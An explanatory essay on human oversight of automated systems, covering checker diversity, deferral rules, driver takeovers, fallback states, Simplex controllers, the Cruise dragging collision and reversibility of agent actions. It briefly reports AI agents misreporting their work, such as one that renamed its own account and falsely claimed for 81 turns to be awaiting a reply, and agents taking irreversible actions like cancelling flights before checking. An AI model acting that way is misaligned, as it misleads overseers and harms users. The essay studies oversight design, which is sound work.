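A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models from five families. For each pair, they measured how often both models accepted the same false claim. They read each model's verdict once from its text output and once with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect truth in the model's internal activity.

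With one kind of probe, pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but their rate of shared error was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but shared error was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

The shared-error formula explains why the precaution does so little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims:

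| Error rate of each model | Error correlation | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 affects only the second term of the formula, while reducing the error rates affects both. A company can easily lose the benefit of diversity by choosing a less accurate checker. This happened to some extent in the experiment, where two families had only one model each, both less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the correlation still fell across families, but shared error fell by about one percentage point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

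The comparison between text outputs and probes also shows why accuracy matters. After matching how often each method accepted claims, Gorbett and colleagues found shared error of 13.3% for the outputs and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs', so nearly all the improvement came from lower error rates. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and several were small or old, so these percentages may not apply to today's best models, but shared error depends on both error rates and correlation for any pair of checks.

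We can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method can't detect an error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models trained to be consistent will tend to make this kind of error.

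### Choosing the second checker

Suppose the hospital's detector misses 10% of bleeds, and the hospital can choose among several second checkers. The miss rates and correlations here are only illustrative:

| Second checker | Miss rate | Error correlation with the detector | Bleeds both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar detector | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| A detector from another family | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% |
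| A more accurate detector | 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| A careless reader with unrelated errors | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |
| An accurate reader with different information | 5% | 0.1 | 1.2% |

The careless reader shares fewer misses with the detector than a similar detector would, but would probably raise many more false alarms. The best choice is an accurate checker with different information, because its errors are rare and less likely to coincide with the detector's.

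A checker can have different information even if it is the same kind of mind as the one it checks. A language model reading another's code has only the same text, but if it also runs the code, it can see whether the program crashes. The extra information has to be good enough to change the answer, and it may help only modestly, as patients' histories did for the radiologists reading chest X-rays.

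Giving the second checker different information matters most when the first checker's evidence doesn't contain the answer. If a bleed is too faint to show on a scan, adding more detectors that use only the scan won't help, but a doctor who notices that the patient has a stiff neck can order another test.

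## When should a machine hand a decision to a person?

A hospital can't have a doctor examine every patient whose scan a detector has already read, so it has to choose which cases the detector passes to a doctor instead of deciding them itself. Engineers call this handoff deferral. The basic rule for when to defer comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on character recognition, both cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025).

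### The deferral rule

Suppose a machine has a chance r of getting a case wrong, and an error costs L. If the machine decides, the expected cost is r × L. If it defers, the hospital pays c for the review, and the reviewer gets the case wrong with probability h, so the expected cost is c + h × L. The machine should therefore defer when

r·L > c + h·L, or r > c/L + h

If an error costs $100, a review costs $2 and the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, deferring a case costs $5 on average ($2 for the review and $3 for the reviewer's errors). The machine should therefore defer when its own risk of error is above 5%. If it decides the case itself, the average cost is $4 at a 4% risk and $10 at a 10% risk.

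Chow's own version gives rejection a fixed cost and leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. With h = 0 and L = 1, the machine defers when r is above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where a machine choosing between two answers decides only if one of them has a probability above 80%. The machine would decide at either 88% or 96%, so its risk estimate can be somewhat inaccurate as long as it falls on the right side of the threshold. The cost of review can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

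The threshold can't fall below the reviewer's own error rate of 3%, however high the stakes. Raising L to 10,000 lowers it only to 3.02%. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, replacing its answer with this reviewer's makes things worse. A hospital could instead require both to approve an irreversible step. If their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly approve a bad step only about 0.03% of the time, though the reviewer would also block some good ones.

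The relevant h is the reviewer's error rate on the cases the machine hands over, and those cases may be hard for everyone. If the machine and the reviewer are each wrong on 20% of faint bleeds, deferring those scans raises the loss from 20 to 22.

A reviewer's error can also override a machine's safe decision. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The car moved only after the worker wrongly answered "No", and it passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Investigators have not yet determined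 the cause.

### A machine that never asks

A machine can only apply the rule to its estimate of r. Suppose it reports a 2% risk on a group of 1,000 scans when the true risk is 20%. The reported risk is below the threshold, so the machine keeps them all. It makes 200 errors, which cost 20,000. Sending all 1,000 scans to the reviewer would have led to 30 errors and cost 5,000, including the reviews. The hospital may not find out, because nobody looks at the scans the machine keeps.

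According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated, and proposed using several thresholds related to the data classes. Several thresholds can help if the errors are consistent. If a hospital knows that its detector understates the risk tenfold for one kind of scan, it can defer those scans at a reported risk of 0.5%, which means a true risk of 5%. To discover the understatement, the hospital would have to check some of the scans that the detector didn't defer.

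### Learning to defer

Chow's rule doesn't consider what a particular reviewer is good at. Learning to defer does, by training the machine around that person's strengths. Campagner and colleagues credit Madras and colleagues with first analysing how this affects collaboration between people and AI. A simple version works like this:

1. The hospital collects old scans with known diagnoses and has its radiologist read them unaided.
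2. Engineers give the machine one more option besides its possible diagnoses, which is to defer.
3. During training, a wrong diagnosis costs the machine L. Deferring costs it c, plus L if the radiologist got that scan wrong.
4. The machine adjusts to reduce its total cost. It learns to defer the scans on which this radiologist does better, and to get better at the ones it keeps.

Here is an example with the same costs as before, in which half of the scans are of each kind:

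| Scans | Machine's error rate | Radiologist's error rate | Cost if the machine decides | Cost if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery | 12% | 2% | 12 | 4 |
| Faint bleeds | 12% | 15% | 12 | 17 |

The radiologist's average error rate is 8.5%, so a rule based on that average would have a threshold of 10.5% and defer every scan, at an average cost of 10.5 per scan. Deferring only the scans taken after surgery lowers the average cost to 8. More training could lower it further, because the machine no longer needs to be accurate on scans it always defers.

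Having the radiologist read enough scans for the machine to find such patterns is expensive. Finding the best division of work is also hard for a computer. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by De Toni and colleagues that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, so a hospital would have to accept an approximate solution.

### Prediction sets

Another method has the machine list every plausible answer. Statisticians call this list a prediction set and usually build it with conformal prediction. Straitouri and colleagues have studied conformal prediction as a way to achieve complementarity, where a person and a machine together perform better than either alone.

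Suppose the hospital sets aside 999 scans with known diagnoses that were not used in training. It records the probability the machine gave to the correct diagnosis on each scan, sorts these from highest to lowest and finds the 900th, say 15%. For each new scan, the machine lists every diagnosis to which it gives at least 15%. If new scans come from the same source as the 999, the list will include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. The machine can decide when the list has one entry and defer to a person when it has more.

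This works even if the machine is overconfident. If it gave the correct diagnosis almost no probability on 20% of the 999 scans, the cut-off would fall close to zero and many lists would become long, so the machine would defer more often.

But the guarantee holds only on average across all scans. Suppose the machine lists one diagnosis for 700 of 1,000 new scans and several for the other 300. If the longer lists always include the right diagnosis, all 100 permitted failures could be among the 700 scans the machine decides itself, and it would be wrong on about 14% of them.

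### Shifted data, new reviewers and overload

Both methods depend on past cases. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the prediction sets may include the right answer much less than 90% of the time, and nothing on the screen would show this. Learning to defer can also fail, because the new images may change both the radiologist's error rates and the machine's.

A change of staff is a bigger problem for learning to defer. Suppose a new radiologist has the opposite strengths, with a 15% error rate on scans taken after surgery and 2% on faint bleeds. The machine keeps deferring the same scans, so the average cost rises from 8 to 14.5, which is higher than the 12 from letting the machine decide everything. A prediction set's guarantee still holds because it covers only the list, but the new radiologist may choose badly from that list.

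Reviewers can also get more requests than they can handle. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

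Ten people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 40 a minute arrive for half an hour, 600 will be waiting at the end, and the last car in the queue will wait 30 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the street may have required moving certain cars first, which is hard if remote staff treat each car separately.

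Waiting time belongs in c, the cost of review. If keeping a car stationary raises c from 2 to 10, the threshold rises from 5% to 13%, and the car should make more decisions itself. Waymo's remedy, which has a similar effect, is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Letting the cars decide more makes sense only if their own estimates remain good during a power cut.

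### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

Because a machine can be confidently wrong, designers also use triggers that don't depend on its confidence. Software can compare new inputs with the training data and flag those that look unfamiliar. This check might have flagged the rotated stretcher that image-recognition networks mistook for a matchstick. It will miss errors on ordinary-looking inputs, and it will send a person many odd cases that the machine would have got right.

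Disagreement between sensors is another useful trigger for handing a decision to a person. If a car's camera shows an empty lane but its radar detects an object, at least one of them is wrong, however high their confidence scores.

AI agents often come across the same kind of contradiction and carry on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on turns without progress would have stopped it.

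An independent checker that reads the unused evidence could catch many such failures, as Wang and colleagues suggest. But they had a language model analyse the runs, and they included only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain many contradictions, so the study can't show how many false alarms the checker would raise.

An action can trigger a review simply because the stakes are high or it can't be undone. A company might require approval for any payment above $10,000 or any command that deletes a database, however confident the agent is. Such rules aren't enough because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore combines fixed checkpoints for named actions with reviews that start when the software coordinating the agents detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs.

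Other rules depend on the location or task. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can activate these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must prompt the driver to take over for planned events, such as leaving the motorway, and for likely but unplanned ones, such as road works, bad weather or missing lane markings. Location rules are easy to test, but they don't cover difficult places that the designers failed to list.

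Every added trigger also creates more requests, including false alarms, which adds to approval fatigue.

### Taking over a moving car

A radiologist can usually take a few minutes over a scan that a machine hands over, but the driver of a moving car has seconds. Researchers measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

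Designing for the average is dangerous because a minority of drivers take much longer. If 90 of 100 drivers need 2 seconds and the other 10 need 9.2, the average is 2.72 seconds, but a 7-second warning is too short for the 10 slow drivers.

Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds' warning before they must take over from an automated car, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still understand the situation poorly after that long. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warning leaves 6 seconds after the driver first steers or brakes, because a driver who has touched the wheel may not yet understand what is happening. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites separate experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning, reacted most safely with 7, and were most aware of the situation with 16 to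 30.

Drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues favour predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. Some real cars give far less warning than any of these studies recommend. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

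The content of the request matters too. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) had 45 people watch driving videos and respond to cues to take over. People responded 50 milliseconds faster to a cue that named the required action, such as a lane change, than to a general warning. When a word puzzle interrupted them after the cue, the advantage shrank to 37 milliseconds. These gains are small and come from a laboratory task that people repeated many times, so a surprised driver on a real road might benefit more or less. The paper also cites earlier work in which more information about the hazard improved drivers' awareness of the situation.

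A good takeover request would briefly tell the driver what the hazard is, what to do and how much time is left. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to turn off films and other distractions on its built-in displays as soon as it asks the driver to take over, but the car can't turn off distractions on the driver's phone. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk, such as stopping.

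Regulators are still deciding when a person counts as ready to take over from a self-driving car. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. By October, four countries and a road safety group had proposed changes, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. One would count a user as "suitably engaged" only if they are physically in a position to operate the controls. Another would have the car give up control gradually as the user takes over, and take some back if the car starts to respond unsafely.

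### How much review do AI agents need?

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review 16 agent systems would need to reach a reliability target. The agents answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to review. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, with a target of 76% correct. Some of the results:

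| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Choosing cases by confidence still saved a lot of work. People reviewing random cases would have had to check about three quarters of them to reach Sonnet 5's 85.6%.

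The Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no threshold can separate those cases from one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

The estimates were well above 76% because Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points higher when they chose the thresholds. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies they tried with that margin held up on new cases, compared with only 46% without it. The comparison between systems is also noisy. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

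Instead of having people review these cases, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which makes any target above 90% unreachable. Even at a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. A company with better or worse reviewers can recalculate from the same data, but it has to run the test again if it changes the agent or the kind of case.

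### Do agents ask at the right moments?

An agent in the middle of a task can also ask a person for a missing fact and then continue. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or confused three to five necessary facts in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking about them, with a language model standing in for the person. These are the results for the database tasks, where passing means succeeding in at least one of three attempts:

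| Model | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The test is deliberately strict, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four only 14% of the time. Ordinary tasks often have fewer gaps, and agents can guess some of the missing details. Training can also help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well, it improved on both kinds of task.

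Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because most gaps show up only after the work begins. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't look at the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps.

Agents can also ask too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task but refuse or ask on the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting sources. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while guessing would get at most 25%. Some agents took an irreversible step before noticing the problem. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. Requiring agents to finish their checks before any irreversible step would prevent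 this failure.

Newer models ask users questions more often, though many of these questions may still be unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On requests for information, where users left out the most detail, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

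Asking didn't reliably improve the results either. On the same tasks, four models did better when they asked and five did worse. Part of the trouble was that 9% of the answers contradicted the task. Agents that received a contradictory answer scored an average of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

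## What should a system do when no reliable decision is available?

Asking a person doesn't help if the answer is wrong or comes too late. The system still has to do something in the meantime, even if it only stands still. Engineers usually choose this fallback in advance, and a bad choice can do more harm than the error that triggered it.

### Stopping, carrying on and slowing down

A fail-safe system enters a safe state when it fails, a condition it can hold with acceptably low risk. In a typical lift, for example, an electromagnet holds the brake open against springs, so a power cut closes the brake and stops the lift. A fail-operational system keeps doing its essential job after a part fails, as when a twin-engined airliner flies on and lands with one engine. A system that degrades gradually gives up more functions as more of its parts fail.

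Robotaxis from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, responded to faults in five ways, depending on severity (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault kept working until the end of the day. If a safety system had a fault that the car could tolerate, it finished its trip and drove back to the depot. If a malfunction put its driving at risk, it pulled over at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually to a stop, avoiding places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

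### When is it safe to stop?

Whether a system can safely stop depends on what it does and where it is. A lift that stops between floors annoys the people inside but keeps them safe. A car on a railway crossing has to get off the rails before it stops. A ventilator that stops will suffocate the patient, so it needs to keep up a basic breathing rhythm and sound an alarm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that an aeroplane can fly in circles when it has no better option, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

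Software can also stop in an unsafe way. If the hospital's haemorrhage detector crashes and leaves scans unflagged, a radiologist may assume they show no haemorrhage. In its safe state, the detector labels those scans "not analysed" and returns them to the ordinary queue.

A system also has to give up early enough to reach its safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet but is no longer safe. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

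stopping distance = v² / 2a

Stopping from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) at a deceleration of 7 m/s² takes 28.6 metres. Once the wall is closer than that, braking can't prevent a collision.

The self-driving industry calls its safe state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this name overstates the safety, because the term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street while moving to reach such a condition.

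### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and fled.

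The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events for Cruise, which filed the analysis with California regulators. Koopman later combined that analysis with evidence about Cruise's remote staff. The times below count from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car predicts paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but considers only whether either will enter its own path |
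| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet ahead of the Cruise car, which is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car pulling over |
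| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet |

According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), she survived with severe injuries.

The car's software got the point of impact wrong. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that tracked objects for the collision detector could see only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the detector placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the rules for a side collision required the car to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the response, because the collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle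 as a possible person.

The car also failed to use evidence that the woman might be underneath it. It had tracked her for more than half a minute, its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her, and she had then vanished a few feet away. Her legs stayed in view of a side camera the whole time. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

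Moving straight away was also a bad default. If dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for another minute, staying put is better whenever the chance that somebody is under the car is above one in 10,000. That chance must be far higher just after the car has hit something that may be a person. The car waited a twentieth of a second before it moved again, while remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. He also suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly, which is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

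It is harder to say whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at the instant she landed, and thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the car could have treated the Nissan's collision, two seconds earlier, as a warning. This seems right, since a computer can respond in much less than two seconds.

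California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 cars and described a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary road tests would probably not have revealed it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which notes that Cruise had by then gone out of business.

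### A simple controller behind a complex one

Cruise's fallback depended on complicated judgements about what the car had hit and where. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, uses a simple fallback instead. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and reports uses in pacemakers and aircraft electronics. The main controller is too complex for anyone to verify fully, so it is paired with a safety controller that does much less but that engineers can prove works. A decision module determines which one is in command. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, and calls the switching rule the hardest part to design.

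*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one such rule, which the decision module applies many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts where the system would be after one short interval of that action.
3. It checks whether the safety controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the safety controller takes over.

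Suppose the car from the earlier example checks ten times a second and travels 2 metres between checks. At 31 metres from the wall, the decision module predicts that the car will be 29 metres away at the next check. The car needs 28.6 metres to stop, so it may continue. At 29 metres, the module predicts 27, which is too short, so the safety controller brakes at once and stops the car 40 centimetres from the wall. Switching to the safety controller doesn't require a diagnosis of why the complex controller was driving at the wall.

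The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A simple controller may react to harmless things because it can't tell them from hazards. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car whose main system missed a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, a safety layer that couldn't tell the lanes apart kept braking, and the car finished only one route in ten. It finished seven in ten once the safety layer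 could use the main system's lane detection. With that addition, the safety proof assumes that the lane detection is correct. The simulation had no other traffic, so it couldn't show whether the needless braking would have caused crashes.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that rely on large AI models, because checks before release cannot guarantee how they will behave. Simplex is harder to apply to software agents. Nobody can write a verified controller that answers customers' letters, though engineers could verify a small program that only blocks commands, suspends the agent's access or restores a saved copy. The decision module is the bigger problem, because engineers can calculate a car's braking distance but have no comparable rule for predicting what a customer will do after receiving a wrong email.

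### Limits, stages and timeouts

An independent limit caps what a system can do without anyone having to predict the consequences. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes in 2012, about 1,500 a second, and lost over $460 million. A separate program that cut the connection after 100,000 orders would have acted in just over a minute. If the losses built up evenly, they would have been about $12 million by then.

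A limit on an AI agent's actions has to be enforced outside the software it restrains. An agent can misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt to spend no more than $500, but it can't overspend on a prepaid card with $500 on it.

Staged execution means trying an action on a small scale first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them and waited, it would have crashed 85,000. An agent that has to change 10,000 customer records could change ten, check them and then continue. Staging works only if errors show up before the next stage begins, so it wouldn't help much with a wrong tax code that nobody notices until the end of the year.

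A timeout determines what happens when nobody answers. For most agent actions, silence should count as refusal. If no one approves a payment within an hour, for example, the agent doesn't make it. Approvals should expire too, because a payment that was correct on Monday may be a duplicate by Friday. Timeouts can also help computers monitor each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe parts that send a regular "heartbeat" signal, so that a monitor can treat a missing signal as a failure.

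Treating silence as refusal makes sense only if doing nothing is safe. The F-16 pilot was silent because he was unconscious, and a system that waited for his permission would have let him crash.

### What can an agent undo?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, the text it is working from, from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but that doesn't unsend an email. Here are some common actions and a reasonable rule for each:

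| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | There is nothing to undo | Allow |
| Edit a file that has saved versions | Yes | Allow |
| Overwrite a database record | Only if the system saved the old value | Save it, then allow |
| Give someone access to a folder | Partly, since they may already have copied the files | Ask first if the files are private |
| Pay an invoice | Sometimes, if the recipient agrees to refund it | Ask first above a set amount |
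| Email a customer | No | Hold for a few minutes, or ask first |
| Delete the only backup | No | Always ask first |

A tool's name isn't enough to tell whether its action can be undone, since the same "write file" command can create a new file or destroy an old one. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) wrote rules that also consider the details of each command, and sorted the actions of 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. They tested a guard based on these classes on 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, they could trace an attack to a particular action, and the guard would have held back all 29 actions. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have held back 18. The guard added nine approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

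Those are good results, but a guard that misses one attack in ten would still catch all 29 about 5% of the time. The classes are also open to dispute. A reviewer working with AI approved 148 ratings, and only 75 of them matched the original ones.

Saving the old state is often better than asking for approval, since it doesn't take up anyone's attention. But Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depends on what has changed since the save. If an agent changes a customer's record at nine and a clerk corrects the same record at ten, restoring the copy from before nine erases the clerk's correction.

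If an action can't be fully undone, designers can pair it with another that compensates for it. For example, an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight, though the traveller might still owe a fee. *POLAR* (2026) works out such recovery steps in advance and shows them to the reviewer before the action is approved. The reviewer then learns, for instance, that refunds take ten days, which a simple "Approve payment?" prompt would leave out.

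Rolling back the agent is easier but often doesn't solve the problem. In the study of failed agent runs described in the previous section, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. *AgentRewind* (2026) is designed to prevent this by restoring the agent and its environment together while keeping a memory of the failed attempts.

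A restored agent may also pay the same invoice twice. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a fixed identifier, so the bank can reject duplicates. An agent writes the request again, perhaps in different words, so the bank may treat it as new. The rollback therefore must not erase the record of completed payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memories, found that few systems can undo their effects on the outside world.

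A stop function has to work even if the agent ignores instructions, so it should cut off the agent's access to its tools instead of sending it a message. It also has to leave the work in a sensible condition. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another, finishing the transfer is safer than stopping halfway, so designers need to mark the points at which the agent may be stopped.

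A stopped system should often stay stopped until somebody has looked at it. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design. A latched stop would have held the Cruise car in place until the remote staff connected.

### What safeguards cost

Needless stops can also cause accidents. Cruise had to recall its software again in 2024 because of unexpected braking, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* warns may lead a vehicle following closely to hit the car from behind. As with the head scans, most alarms can be false when real emergencies are rare. If a car encounters one real emergency every million miles and brakes needlessly once every 10,000 miles, it makes 100 needless stops for every useful one. That may still be worthwhile on an empty street at 20 mph, but probably not on a motorway.

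Service also suffers. If a company's agents, like the simulated car that kept braking, finished only one job in ten, the company would soon remove the safeguard or go back to doing the work by hand.

People who find a safeguard annoying may switch it off, as many users of Claude Code have done with permission requests. One F-16 pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by the plane's automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably make pilots turn it off. Because of this risk, the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To set the timing, they asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The system was to act only within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots could also turn the system off, which made them trust it more. More false alarms are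 acceptable in lifts, because passengers can usually take the stairs.

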